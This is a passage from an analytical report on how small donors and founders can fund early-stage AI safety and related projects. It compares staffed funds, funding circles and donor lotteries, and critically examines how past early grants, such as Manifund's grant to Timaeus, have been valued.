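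Applications closed on 23 August, and Habryka had promised recommendations by about 23 October. As of 1 November, Lightcone Commons had published no list of grants, but Manifold Markets, a forecasting site, announced that day that the funders had decided to give it $275,000. Because the grant is large and Manifold has existed for years, it shows little about how new teams did.

The second round is due to close in mid-December. Lightcone Commons now aims to hold a round every month, which Habryka thinks would cut the average wait for a decision to two or three weeks. SFF takes five months from application deadline to funding decisions, according to *SFF is very suboptimal*. Monthly rounds would suit a founder who needs an answer before leaving a job, as long as evaluators who found one SFF round exhausting can keep up that pace.

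## Staffed funds and donor lotteries

Donors with too little money or time for Lightcone Commons can delegate the decision entirely. They can give to a staffed fund, which pools donations and has managers who choose every grant. Or they can enter a donor lottery, in which donors pay into a pot and one of them, drawn at random, decides where all of it goes.

### The Long-Term Future Fund

The Long-Term Future Fund began in 2017 as a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), when few other funders supported AI safety. Donors could give any amount, and anyone with an early-stage project could apply at any time without an introduction. Most of the managers did the kind of work they funded, such as technical research or running an organisation, and judged applications part-time. EA Funds, which ran the fund, reports more than 820 grants totalling just under $35 million, an average of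 about $42,000 each.

According to Manifund, the fund made 100 to 200 grants a year through 2024, totaling $5 million to $6 million annually. A public database records only 20 grants, totaling $1.2 million, for 2025. The database is incomplete, and for 2026 it lists $0.69 million while EA Funds' own payout chart shows $1.52 million. But even if the true total for 2025 was double the recorded one, the fund gave less than half of what it used to.

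The managers closed the fund in August 2026. Caleb Parikh, who led it, gave his reasons in EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*. He didn't explain the drop in 2025, but some of the problems that led to the closure could also have slowed the fund's grants.

One problem was friction with CEA, which bore the legal risk. CEA could handle most grants comfortably, but many of Parikh's favourites went to individuals, to companies or to work close to policy advocacy. These grants were legally complex or could hurt CEA's reputation, and they took a disproportionate amount of time. Parikh ended up considering only grants that CEA could manage. He thought this was a reasonable trade-off for CEA, but he didn't want to keep making it. Donors could hardly have noticed, because a list of grants doesn't show which projects the managers avoided for administrative reasons.

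The managers also had other work that seemed more valuable to them. One manager, Oliver Habryka, had just started Lightcone Commons. Other funders had also set up large programmes for the technical research and career changes that the fund had supported when few others did.

Parikh also doubted Coefficient Giving's view that a shortage of evaluators' time was the main obstacle to spending billions of dollars well. He thought people who notice important ideas that others underrate were scarcer, and that full-time grantmakers struggle to notice such ideas because they spend little time on research or building organisations. He accepted that dedicated staff are better at processing many small applications, which was most of the fund's work.

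The fund had about $3.7 million left. Its managers decided to give roughly $2.8 million to existing applicants and similar projects, mostly through the first Lightcone Commons round, and $0.9 million to a successor. Habryka was on both sides of the Lightcone arrangement, so Lightcone waived its 5% fee, which would have been about $100,000 on a $2 million contribution. One reader approved but pointed out that a larger conflict of interest remained, since many applicants would be friends or former colleagues of the people choosing whom to fund.

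### The Transformative AI Fund

EA Funds gave the successor a new name, the Transformative AI Fund, because it thought the old fund's record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people. The same reasoning applies to any fund, which gives donors a reason to check whether the people who made its best grants still work there.

Lowe Lundin heads the new fund full-time. He previously led Meta Charity Funders and the AI grantmaking at the Astralis Foundation. According to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*, grants are typically $10,000 to $150,000 and rarely exceed $300,000. The initial $900,000 would pay for six grants of $150,000 or ninety of $10,000, so the fund is trying to raise much more.

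A full-time head is nearly the opposite of the old fund's part-time model. EA Funds hopes to repeat the success of its Animal Welfare Fund, which raised significant sums after its leader went full-time and hired a team. The old fund's last two years suggest that part-time managers can't be relied on to keep small grants moving, but they don't show that a full-time manager will choose better projects. Parikh's worry about losing touch with the work also applies directly to Lundin. Parikh will advise the fund. Lundin can still support individuals and companies, and EA Funds says it is trying to reduce the legal friction of doing so.

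The fund argues for acting now partly because Nan Ransohoff estimates that AI wealth could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to what donors intend to give. Ransohoff argues that the next 12 to 18 months will largely determine whether there are enough organisations to use that money. EA Funds concludes that donors should pay for small experiments before this money arrives. If the forecast is right, it supports seed funding of any kind, including circles.

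By 1 November, nearly three months after the launch, Manifund could find no public record of the new fund's grants. The fund aims to answer applicants in six to eight weeks but warned that it may take longer. It has promised a first quarterly report before the end of 2026, which will give donors who can wait much more information.

### The Emerging Challenges Fund

Longview Philanthropy also ran a fund open to any donor, the Emerging Challenges Fund. Longview reports that 2,171 donors gave the fund $1.5 million in 2025, an average of about $690 each. That average is less than a twentieth of the minimum for Catalyze's circle.

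The fund supported policy and research on risks from AI, engineered pathogens and nuclear weapons. It described six grants for 2025, which would average $250,000 if they used the whole year's donations. Longview wanted the fund's work to be "legible", meaning that ordinary donors could understand the case for it. Longview kept more ambitious, uncertain or confidential projects for private funds, which it offers to people who give over $100,000. Small donors could therefore rely on Longview's staff to choose grants, but couldn't support its riskier projects, the kind that seed funding circles fund.

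Longview Philanthropy announced in *Emerging Challenges Fund* that the fund would close after a final round in 2026. Longview explained that running a public fund across several causes takes sustained attention, and that it is better placed to advise major donors. The decision is understandable, because Longview directed over $75 million in 2025, and the fund brought in about 2% of that amount while adding more than two thousand donors to keep informed.

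The two closures left small donors with few vetted choices. Giving What We Can had assessed both funds and divided its own Risks and Resilience Fund between them. *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* reports that Giving What We Can's researchers approached eight possible replacements, but only Longview's nuclear weapons fund was ready for evaluation in 2026. Giving What We Can plans to assess the Transformative AI Fund in early 2027. Until then, it will hold back at least part of the money it receives from October 2026, which protects donors from a hasty choice but delays grants in what EA Funds considers a crucial period.

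### Larger programmes with seed money

Founders have more choice than small donors do. Several organisations with full-time staff now offer first grants:

| Programme | Size of grant | How founders apply | Reported record |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot Impact's Seed Grants | $20,000 to $200,000 | 45-minute form, decision in about four weeks | 19 grants worth $1.5 million |
| Coefficient Giving's Project Tailwind | $200,000 to $2 million before the seed stage, then $2 million to $20 million | Expression of interest | Launched in September 2026 |
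| Halcyon Futures | Up to $3 million for nonprofits | Email | 30 organisations and companies launched |

BlueDot's grants average about $79,000 and cover a project's first 6 to 12 months, according to BlueDot's *Grants*. Applicants don't need to have taken a BlueDot course, but BlueDot can't send money to some countries, including China and India. It also introduces grantees to larger funders.

BlueDot's *Programs* advertises Incubator Week, five days in San Francisco in which people find out whether they would make good co-founders. Teams can leave with up to $200,000. Manifund reports that earlier cohorts had 50 participants and raised more than $10 million from outside funders. BlueDot can fund its teams itself, whereas Catalyze has to find donors for its teams.

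Coefficient Giving starts with a list of organisations it thinks should exist, then looks for people to run them. Its *Project Tailwind* describes hiring talent scouts, paying a bounty for successful referrals and arranging pitch days. Coefficient Giving can also move fast for a founder it already wants. Twelve days after first speaking with Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician with a Fields Medal, it approved $10 million for him to set up an AI safety institute. Founders without that kind of reputation should probably expect to wait longer.

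Halcyon Futures is an incubator, grantmaker and investor. It pays up to $500,000 to help someone change careers and invests up to $5 million or more in companies. Halcyon says its organisations have raised $500 million in follow-on funding, an average of nearly $17 million each. But the total includes companies, and a few large investments could account for most of it. It is also unclear how much the organisations would have raised without Halcyon.

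### What this leaves for circles

A founder who fits one of these programmes has little reason to wait for a circle. BlueDot's grants cover most of the range that Catalyze thought could launch an organisation, and founders can apply year-round. BlueDot's staff can also spend longer investigating a proposal than a busy circle member can. Twenty Catalyze members giving the minimum would fund nearly four grants a year of BlueDot's average size.

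But the closures in 2026 show the risk of relying on staffed funds. Parikh and Longview stopped to pursue other career plans or organisational priorities, and neither said that good small projects had run out. The newer programmes could close for similar reasons. A circle can also disband, but it doesn't depend on one manager staying in the job.

The new programmes are also less independent than they look. In 2025 Coefficient Giving gave BlueDot a three-year grant of $25.6 million, more than a third of the $71 million that BlueDot's chief executive says it has raised. Lundin heads his own fund and is also an evaluator for Lightcone Commons. A founder who applies to all of the programmes will still get several separate decisions, but a change in Coefficient Giving's priorities could affect more than one of their budgets.

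Circle members who give up the tax deduction can pay individuals directly and avoid some of the friction that wore down Parikh. The argument that circles find projects a fund's staff would miss is weaker. EA Funds makes this argument for open applications, which can bring in ideas that no funder thought to request. Catalyze's circle gets its proposals mostly from Catalyze's own graduates, so it offers less of this benefit than the Transformative AI Fund.

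A circle may now be most useful as a second funder. If BlueDot gives a team $100,000 and the team needs $200,000, ten members could add $10,000 each, and the team would no longer depend on one source. The members would save time if BlueDot shared its due diligence. Members who want to make the first grant should look for projects that the staffed programmes can't or won't support, and find out why.

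### How a donor lottery works

Donors who can't join a circle, or don't know which fund to trust, can enter a donor lottery, which randomly selects who does the research. Shulman (2016) proposed this in *Donor lotteries* for people whose donations are too small to justify much study.

Suppose a donor pays $15,000 into a lottery with a $100,000 pot. The donor gets a 15% chance of directing the whole pot, so on average they direct $15,000, the same as if they had given it directly. The lottery doesn't increase the amount of money going to charity.

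Suppose 40 hours of research would let the donor do 10% more good with each dollar. If they value their time at $50 an hour, the research costs $2,000. For a $15,000 donation, it adds only as much good as another $1,500 would, so it isn't worth doing. For a $100,000 donation, it adds as much as another $10,000 would, which is well above the cost.

| | Give directly and do the research | Enter the lottery and do the research only after winning |
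|---|---|---|
| Average amount directed | $15,000 | $15,000 |
| Average gain from research | $1,500 | $1,500 |
| Average time spent | 40 hours | 6 hours |
| Average gain minus the cost of time | −$500 | $1,200 |

In general, suppose a donor gives *d* towards a pot of *P*, and research costs *c* and raises the value of each dollar by a fraction *g*. Researching and giving directly has a net gain of *gd* − *c*. Entering the lottery has an expected net gain of (*d*/*P*)(*gP* − *c*), which equals *gd* − (*d*/*P*)*c*. The expected benefit of the research is the same, but the donor pays on average only *d*/*P* of its cost, or 15% in this example.

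On average, the donor loses nothing by entering the lottery, even if the other entrants would waste the money, as people often worry. The donor has an 85% chance of losing, in which case someone else directs their $15,000, an average loss of $12,750. They have a 15% chance of winning and directing $85,000 of other people's money, an average gain of $12,750. Shulman makes an exception for entrants who would fund something harmful and do it more effectively with a larger sum.

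According to Giving What We Can's *Donor Lottery*, each donor's chance of winning is their donation divided by a fixed pot size, so it doesn't depend on how many people enter. A wealthy benefactor guarantees the pot and holds any unclaimed tickets. If entries exceed the pot, the organisers open a second one. They pick the winner using a public random number from a US government agency, so nobody has to trust them to draw fairly. Winners only recommend grants, as with a donor-advised fund.

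A lottery winner can also make grants that are too large for one small donor. In the hypothetical Catalyze round, a winner with $100,000 could have launched Team C alone, while a member with $15,000 could not. Shulman suggested that small donors aim for pots of $50,000 to $500,000, because the winner of a larger pot might overlook small opportunities or give one project more than it can use well.

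The lottery is a poor choice for a donor who already knows a tiny team that needs $15,000. The team would rather have the money for certain than a 15% chance of $100,000, because the first few thousand dollars matter most. It is also awkward to pay individuals informally from a pot held by a charity, and a donor's private knowledge is often most valuable for those grants.

### What winners did

Eighteen people put $45,650 into the first lottery, which the AI researcher Paul Christiano backed from his donor-advised fund. Timothy Telleen-Lawton contributed $5,050, which gave him an 11% chance, and won in January 2017.

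Telleen-Lawton wrote in *Donor Lottery Debrief* (2020) that with $5,000 he would have spent a couple of hours choosing among organisations he already knew. With about $46,000 to give, he instead looked for projects that would act differently because of his money. In 2017 he gave $25,000 to the Czech Association for Effective Altruism, the largest donation it had received. After talking to one of its leaders, he estimated that the money let it hire its first full-time employee at least eight months sooner. In 2020 he gave $23,500 to Epidemic Forecasting, a new group that wanted to help governments respond to Covid-19. The group was deciding how many people to hire and couldn't easily wait for larger funders.

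Both were early grants of the kind a seed circle might make, but he took more than three years to make them. He thought he had lost at least $5,000 in investment returns by paying too little attention to the money, and that his biggest mistake was not telling people he was looking for projects. Neither organisation knew about him until he or a friend found it. He believed that living among effective altruists in the San Francisco Bay Area had helped, so a winner with fewer contacts might have found less. He kept looking for similar projects to fund with his own money, and in 2026 he was one of the first funders of Lightcone Commons.

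The winner of the next lottery took a more formal approach. In *2017 donor lottery report*, Gleave (2018) described how he had compared several organisations. He wrote the report mainly for other donors, since some of the organisations still needed money. One reader admired the work but worried that future winners would feel obliged to make only grants they could justify in public. Karnofsky had warned against the same pressure in his essay on hits-based giving.

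Winning a donor lottery doesn't necessarily lead someone to do more research. *Mildly Against Donor Lotteries* is by a donor who once gave away enough each year to be in much the same position as a winner. He spent little time deciding where to give, and that time didn't change his views. He also suggested that a small donor who publishes good research can influence other people's giving without winning a lottery. In the discussion of *Why you should give to a donor lottery this giving season*, a reader agreed that entering made sense for an individual but questioned whether one winner would allocate the money better than many donors deciding separately.

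The pots grew to up to $2 million, but they depended on the benefactor. Giving What We Can ran three draws in January 2023, for $2 million, $500,000 and $100,000, and the benefactor won all three. The next year the benefactor was no longer available, and Giving What We Can cut the pot to $100,000.

Giving What We Can announced in *GWWC is retiring 10 initiatives* (2025) that it would stop running its donor lottery to concentrate on its giving pledge. It had held 16 lotteries with $4.7 million in winnings since 2018, the last in January 2025. It was looking for a new host.

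Donors can still organise their own lotteries. Shulman suggested that a few friends pool their donations and draw one name, with each person's odds proportional to their contribution. Circle members could do this with part of their budgets. If ten members each put in $15,000, the winner would have $150,000 to grant and a good reason to spend weeks on due diligence, while the other nine would keep the rest of their budgets for proposals they wanted to judge themselves.

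## What became of early grants

Manifund believes one early grant has already paid for its whole regranting programme. In August 2023, four of its regrantors gave $143,200 to Timaeus, a new AI safety research group. Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) values that funding at $7.6 million, more than the programme's total budget to date of $5.2 million. If that estimate is right, the programme was worth its budget even if every other grant achieved nothing.

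### From $143,200 to $7.6 million

Timaeus began as a six-month project on developmental interpretability, which studies how structure forms inside a neural network as it trains. Evan Hubinger gave $100,000, and Rachel Weinberg, Marcus Abramovitch and Ryan Kidd supplied the rest of its initial funding. SFF added $455,000 later that year, and Coefficient Giving made grants of $2 million and $1.5 million in 2025. In June 2026 Timaeus announced that it was merging into Resolution, a new nonprofit that also recruited researchers from the UK AI Security Institute. Coefficient Giving granted Resolution $160 million, its largest AI safety grant so far.

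Manifund calculates the return as if Timaeus had been a start-up:

1. Timaeus raised $599,700 in 2023.
2. Timaeus deserves credit for 20% of Resolution's $160 million, which is $32 million.
3. $32 million is 53 times $599,700.
4. The regrantors' $143,200, multiplied by 53, comes to $7.6 million.

The third step compares amounts raised, but an investor cares about what the company is worth. To estimate worth from donations, Manifund assumes that all donations in a year form one funding round and that the organisation sells the same share of its "impact equity" in every round. If a start-up sells a tenth of its equity for $600,000, it is worth $6 million. If it later sells a tenth for $32 million, it is worth $320 million, or 53 times as much.

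The 20% is Manifund's guess. Manifund thought that about half of Resolution's founding team came from Timaeus, then chose a lower figure in case Geoffrey Irving, who leads Resolution, deserved much of the credit. Resolution lists seven founders, four of them from Timaeus. But Coefficient Giving's explanation of the grant described "a new organization led by Geoffrey Irving" and did not mention Timaeus.

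### How much the assumptions matter

Small changes to the calculation decide whether the grant paid for the programme:

| Change to Manifund's calculation | Multiple | Value of the $143,200 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53 | $7.6 million |
| Timaeus gets half the credit for Resolution | 133 | $19.1 million |
| Timaeus gets a tenth of the credit | 27 | $3.8 million |
| Only the unconditional $108 million counts | 36 | $5.2 million |
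| Each later round dilutes earlier donors by 20% | 27 | $3.9 million |
| Only the $108 million counts, with 20% dilution | 18 | $2.6 million |

The $108 million figure comes from Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. The other $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing it needs. Without that $52 million, the stake is worth almost exactly what the programme cost.

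Manifund's calculation does not account for dilution, the reduction in existing investors' share of a start-up when it sells new shares. Timaeus raised money in 2024, 2025 and 2026. If it had sold 20% of itself in each round, the first donors would keep 0.8³, or 51%, of their original share. Their stake would be worth less than $5.2 million if each round sold more than about 12%.

AI safety funders have also become much richer. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024, and expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. A group that kept the same share of that budget would have grown about sixfold in two years. Adjusting for that growth, as investors do when they compare a company's return with the market's, would reduce the 53 to about nine.

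### What the regrantors bought

The regrantors own no part of Resolution, so they cannot sell a stake and give the $7.6 million to the next team. Manifund presents the sale as something that might happen if there were a market in charitable impact.

A more basic problem is that the $160 million is a cost. Coefficient Giving could have spent it on something else, so Resolution adds only the difference between what it achieves and what the next-best grants would have achieved. If those grants would have done 90% as much good, Resolution's existence is worth $16 million to Coefficient Giving, and Timaeus's 20% of that is $3.2 million. Manifund's regrantors supplied 24% of the 2023 money, so they could claim at most about $760,000, and less once later donors are credited. That would still be an excellent return, at five times what they gave, but it would not pay for the programme. Nobody yet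 knows whether Resolution will do better than the alternatives, and its founders describe their research as a set of bets, "all of which could fail".

It is also unclear how much difference the first grant made. In *What makes a good "regrant"?*, a review for Manifund, Richardson (2025) thought Timaeus would probably have received its later funding anyway, but credited the regrant with starting the work several months sooner and making the team more secure. Timaeus co-founder Jesse Hoogland also says the money let the team start months earlier, and he is "pretty sure" that the public support helped it win later grants.

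Resolution might have opened in the same month of 2026 even if Timaeus had started four months later in 2023, though perhaps with a less experienced team. Resolution's founders say they launched when they did partly because AI models had recently become able to run experiments and make progress in mathematics. Irving and his colleagues also had to be ready to leave the AI Security Institute.

The calculation also can't help a donor choose between Manifund and SFF, because it gives no extra credit for donating first. It treats all 2023 donations as one round, so SFF's $455,000 gets the same 53-fold return and would now be worth about $24 million.

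Manifund chose Timaeus as its example of success after seeing how its grants turned out. This matters less under hits-based giving, where one big enough success outweighs many failures. But the best-looking of many grants probably looks better than it is, and one success is weak evidence of how often another will come. Manifund's regrantors had backed 201 projects by mid-2026, many of them too young to judge. A single hit in 201 is consistent, at the 95% level, with a true success rate anywhere from about 1 in 8,000 to 1 in 36.

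### Why Manifund counts later funding

Manifund wants charity to reward early donors the way markets reward early investors. Currently, a donor who makes an excellent early grant gains little influence from it. Investors compete to back a promising company, but donors often play what Manifund calls "funder chicken", in which each waits for another to pay so they can save their own budget. Austin Chen saw regrantors do this with Timaeus and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for scheming. The regrantors all thought the two groups deserved money, but none were sure whose budget it should come from.

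Counting returns would also change how donors judge a fund. Many funds can say they supported MATS, the research training programme, but Manifund thinks the first donation to MATS was worth orders of magnitude more than one today. It also thinks speed matters because AI is moving so fast. In the forecast *AI 2040*, the leading company is only three months ahead when it fully automates AI research, so Manifund considers it very valuable to help a safety project start three months sooner.

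The size of the next grant is not a good measure of what a project achieved, even though there are good reasons to reward early donors. Follow-on grants are easy to look up, arrive within a year or two, and show that somebody else was willing to pay. They are weaker evidence when the later funder relied on the earlier one. Manifund says the regrantors' published reasons for backing Timaeus helped Timaeus when it applied to larger funders such as SFF. If SFF gave partly because Hubinger had, its grant does little to confirm that Hubinger was right.

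How successful an early grant looks also depends on when someone checks. In *Some fun lessons I learned as a junior regrantor*, Joel Becker took some comfort that most of his grantees had later raised significant money from others. The notable exception was ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China and technology that had received the largest share of his budget. Other funders have since backed ChinaTalk, and Manifund now lists it among its best grants.

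Manifund has tried to get closer to measuring results with "impact certificates". Investors buy shares in a project, which pay out if a judge later awards the project a prize for what it did. The judge can look at what the project has done, while a grantmaker considering further funding mostly has to guess what it will do next. The first round in 2023 divided $30,000 among 20 forecasting projects. Manifund rated the certificates 7 out of 10 that year and thought the hardest part was persuading funders to pay for finished work.

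### The rest of Manifund's list

Manifund argues that a handful of hits is enough to show that the programme is worthwhile. Besides Timaeus, it names six recipients:

| Recipient | Regrant | Earlier funding | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rob Long | $7,200, October 2023 | None reported | Founded Eleos AI, which has raised over $2 million and evaluated the welfare of the AI model Claude Opus 4 |
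| Neuronpedia | $2,500, July 2023 | None | Became a tool that Google DeepMind and Anthropic use to study the inside of AI models |
| Joseph Bloom | $25,000, July 2023 | None reported | Released a widely used software library and now leads model transparency at the UK AI Security Institute |
| WMDP benchmark | $190,000, January 2024 | None reported | Became the standard test in research on making AI models forget hazardous knowledge |
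| ChinaTalk | $38,000, September 2023 to August 2024 | Emergent Ventures, 2019 | Grew to five full-time staff |
| Apollo Research | $335,000, August to December 2023 | $2 million from Open Philanthropy and SFF | Grew from eight people to about forty |

Manifund says it was ChinaTalk's first outside funder, but Marginal Revolution's *The third cohort of Emergent Ventures recipients* (2019) lists ChinaTalk's founder, Jordan Schneider, as receiving a grant for his newsletter and podcast on Chinese technology. The regrants may still have made a large difference. Before them, ChinaTalk ran part-time on $35,000 a year, and by 2025 its newsletter had grown from 26,000 subscribers to 51,000.

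Bloom already had a strong record as an independent researcher, and a private donor gave him another $25,000 through Manifund. Manifund estimates a tenfold return for Apollo because it thinks Apollo's new company raised about $20 million in 2026. It acknowledges that this success is less exciting because larger funders had funded Apollo first. Investors in the company may hope for a profit, so their money is even weaker evidence about safety than a grant would be.

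The investment analogy gives an odd result in Long's case. If he raised nothing else in 2023, Becker's $7,200 grant, which covered five weeks of pay, would now be worth over $2 million, because it would be credited with everything Eleos has raised. Long called the grant "absolutely clutch". It let him do research instead of applying for jobs, which is a much better reason to think it mattered than the $2 million figure.

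The WMDP grant came from Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety. Richardson had criticised another of Hendrycks's regrants, $250,000 for a publication at the Center. Hendrycks replied that the WMDP grant would be a fairer example because it was similar and had had more time to produce results. Manifund's list of hits may therefore include the kind of grant that Richardson thought deserved extra scepticism.

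Manifund chose the list by asking the AI system Claude to rank its past regrants in hindsight, then using six of the top eight entries. The seven recipients, including Timaeus, together received about $741,000, or 15% of the programme's money. Manifund publishes no systematic record of results for the other projects.

Richardson discussed three grants that he considered poor fits for regranting. They were $200,000 to Epoch AI for a confidential benchmark, which he feared might speed up AI development, the $250,000 to Hendrycks's publication, and $100,000 to SaferAI, a policy group that he worried was growing too fast for its inexperienced leaders. He was not calling them failures, and Chen thought some of the recipients deserved much more money. But the three received $550,000, almost as much as Manifund's six other hits combined.

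In its own review of the programme's first year, Manifund gave regrantors with large budgets 7 out of 10 and those with small budgets 8. Halfway through, the anonymous main donor thought the grants were somewhat better than expected. Much of the large-budget regrantors' money was unspent until the last weeks of 2023, when several of them made grants in a hurry. Manifund doubted that this was because the best opportunities had all appeared in December.

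### The Long-Term Future Fund's early grants

Nuño Sempere, a forecaster who later became a Manifund regrantor, reviewed the fund's November 2018 and April 2019 rounds in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021). He covered every grant except five, worth $195,000, which he left out because of possible conflicts of interest. The grantees had had at least two years to produce something. He searched briefly for each on Google and two online forums and compared what he found with what he would have expected from the grant.

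| Outcome | Grants | Money | Share of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 | 22% |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 | 18% |
| Less successful than hoped | 3 | $80,000 | 10% |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 | 14% |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 | 36% |

By this count, 11 of the 23 grants (48%) met or beat expectations, and they received 41% of the money. Sempere summarises the success rate as 30 to 40%. The outcomes of six grants remained unknown after the search, and these grants received more money than any other group. If all six had succeeded, the rate would be 74%.

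He first took silence as a sign of failure, then followed up some of the grants and found unpublished or hard-to-find work. He thought the results were disappointing at first sight but might mean that the fund was taking the right amount of risk. The results can't show whether it was, because a grant that "succeeded as expected" might have had very modest aims, and the categories don't measure the size of a success.

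Two published examples show how Sempere judged the grants. Robert Miles received $39,000 to make videos about AI alignment. His average views rose from about 20,000 to 107,000, and the grant worked out at around seven cents a view. Sempere rated this as better than expected. But Miles also had income from supporters, and nobody knew whether the videos had produced any researchers or donors. A community centre in Moscow received $50,000 and met expectations. Its organiser reported that the money kept it open until 2020, after which it supported itself.

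Sempere kept the other assessments private because a bad public review could hurt someone who had taken a reasonable risk, especially if the review was wrong. He shared them with some of the fund's managers, who found them at least somewhat useful. Grantees with experience of the work they proposed did significantly better, which suggests that people should show they can do something before asking for money. He acknowledges that this rule favours those who can afford to work unpaid.

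### ACX Grants, failures included

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, has published a fuller record of his programme, ACX Grants. AI safety is one of many fields it funds, along with science, policy, animal welfare and technology. Its first two rounds, announced in late 2021 and early 2024, cost about $3 million.

In 2022 Alexander asked the first group of grantees to rate their progress from 1 to 10, where 5 meant "about as well as expected". Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants project updates* reports an average of 6.5. Of the 33 projects with a published score, 24 rated themselves above 5 and five rated themselves below it. Alexander wondered whether applicants had been too modest at first, were now exaggerating, or had done better than expected.

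Later events suggest some caution about those scores. A team building software to check the design of drug trials rated itself 10 and had already won more money from the FTX Future Fund. It greatly improved its methods, then dropped the project for AI safety research after the release of GPT-4. A group developing open-source vaccines rated itself 6, but by 2025 Alexander thought it had mostly fizzled out. In 2022 he had suggested that the programme's most important result might be the larger grants several of his grantees received from the Future Fund, which collapsed soon afterwards.

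Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates* reports on 73 projects from both rounds, mostly in the grantees' own words. Alexander doesn't sort them into successes and failures, but the record is uneven. Seventeen projects sent no update, and he could find no information on two of those. Two grantees returned the money. Several others changed direction when their first plans proved impossible, including a researcher who concluded that he could not influence how the World Health Organization chooses flu strains for vaccines.

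Some of the AI safety grants had encouraging results. An anonymous graduate student used a grant to travel to job interviews and now leads safety research at a university. Another grant helped found an Australian lobbying group, now called Good Ancestors, which testified to the country's Senate about AI safety. Alexander thinks the group's influence on the government goes a substantial way towards justifying the cost of the whole programme, but he is wary of this judgement because lobbyists are good at making themselves sound successful.

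Alexander's estimate of the programme's total value is deliberately rough, and he calls it a sanity check. Three start-ups among the grantees were worth about $50 million together, on old valuations. An investor at that stage typically gets about 5%, which would be $2.5 million. Start-ups made up only about a fifth of the grants, so if the charitable four-fifths did equally well, they would add a notional $10 million. The total of $12.5 million is about four times what the programme spent, but only the $2.5 million is based on real companies, and much of that came from one outlier. Unlike Manifund's calculation, Alexander's counts only the small share an early investor gets and includes the cost of all the failures.

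One of the start-ups was Manifold, the forecasting site, which received $20,000. Its founders later created Manifund, which now helps run ACX Grants and says Manifold would not have got off the ground without the grant. By Manifund's reasoning, ACX Grants could claim part of the return on Timaeus, and so could the Future Fund regrantor whose offer started Manifold's next funding round. Alexander says he probably can't take full credit for everything Manifold's founders did with his $20,000.

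Alexander was disappointed to find that people with strong credentials usually did better than small, scrappy teams. Innovate Animal Ag, which promotes technology to avoid killing male chicks, was founded by a former Google engineer and already had money from Open Philanthropy when he funded it. It did outstanding work, but he wasn't sure how much difference his grant had made. He also found that quick replies and clear writing were good signs. When he suspected that a project would reach an interesting halfway point and then stall, he was nearly always right.

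### Difference made, harm and failure

To judge an early grant's effect, donors need to know both what the organisation changed in the world and what the grant changed for the organisation. Outside evaluators estimate that Innovate Animal Ag brought its technology to the United States over seven years sooner. That is good evidence of the organisation's effect, but it does not show what Alexander's grant changed, since the group might have found the money elsewhere. The grant to the Moscow centre apparently kept it open, but Sempere could not easily tell how much good the centre did.

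None of these reviews followed rejected applicants. A reader of Astral Codex Ten suggested contacting them to see how many had made progress anyway. This would be easy to do for the next round, since Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) reports 654 applications and 42 grants, which leaves 612 applicants to ask. Manifund has a smaller group to follow up with. In the rush at the end of 2023, it turned down two recommendations only because the budget had run out.

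Harm is even harder to detect. Follow-on funding can't be negative, so a project that speeds up dangerous AI would look like a success if it raised enough money. The lowest grade in Sempere's review is "not successful", so a harmful project would get the same grade as one that did nothing. Alexander heard from grantmakers who feared that a lobbying group they had funded was doing harm by taking attention from better ones, even though it looked excellent from outside. Only someone who knows the field would be likely to notice such harm, and the grantee has no reason to report it.

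Reviews that cover a whole set of grants capture failures much better, but some grantees don't reply, and those who have achieved nothing are probably less likely to. A missing reply doesn't prove that a grant failed, though. The Good Science Project sent Alexander no update in 2025, and he still concluded from public evidence that it had influenced Congress.

Reviewers also need to look at individual grants, not only organisations. Timaeus later asked for $670,000 on Manifund for four more projects and received $80,680. In *Final update and close-out (August 2026)*, the team reported that it had not tried to complete all four projects, partly because it lacked the money. It also reported that one resulting piece of work was never published, though other research did build on it. This modest grant would look as good as the first on a list of famous grantees.

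### A fair test of regrantors

Most of what these reviews lack is easy to record before a grant and almost impossible to reconstruct afterwards. A regrantor could write down, for every grant:

- the chance that the project would go ahead without the money, and how much later it would start;
- which other funders have supported it, refused it or are still deciding;
- what it should achieve by a fixed date, and how likely that is;
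- the worst plausible result, and who would be able to notice it.

Timaeus's original proposal promised research papers and said that by the end the team should know whether developmental interpretability "has legs". Richardson later thought it did, though he said he was not well placed to judge the research. If the regrantors had also written down how likely they thought SFF was to fund the team anyway, donors would now have a much better idea of what the $143,200 achieved.

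Forecasts make it possible to compare regrantors even when most of their grants fail. Suppose two regrantors each make twenty grants, and none is a major success. The one who gave each grant a 10% chance of major success could have been unlucky, but the one who gave each a 50% chance clearly misjudged them.

The strongest test would compare funded projects with similar ones that got nothing. Regrantors could fund their clear favourites as usual, then draw lots among the projects they find hard to rank. The grantmaking.ai round came close to this by accident, because reviewers endorsed 91 projects but there was only enough money for 33. The other 58 are a useful but imperfect comparison, because the organisers presumably funded the projects they liked best.

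Comparing funded and unfunded teams requires a large sample. If grants raise the share of teams still working after two years from 30% to 50%, researchers would need about 93 funded and 93 unfunded teams for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. To detect a rise in major successes from 1% to 5%, they would need about 280 of each. No single regrantor makes that many grants, so Manifund, SFF and other funders would have to keep the same records and combine them.

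Judges could then grade the results after two years and again after five, without knowing which regrantor chose a project or which projects got money. They should record follow-on funding separately from what the project achieved, and ask later funders whether the first grant influenced them. Funders could publish totals for each regrantor without naming the grantees who failed, which would address Sempere's worry about hurting people who took a reasonable risk.
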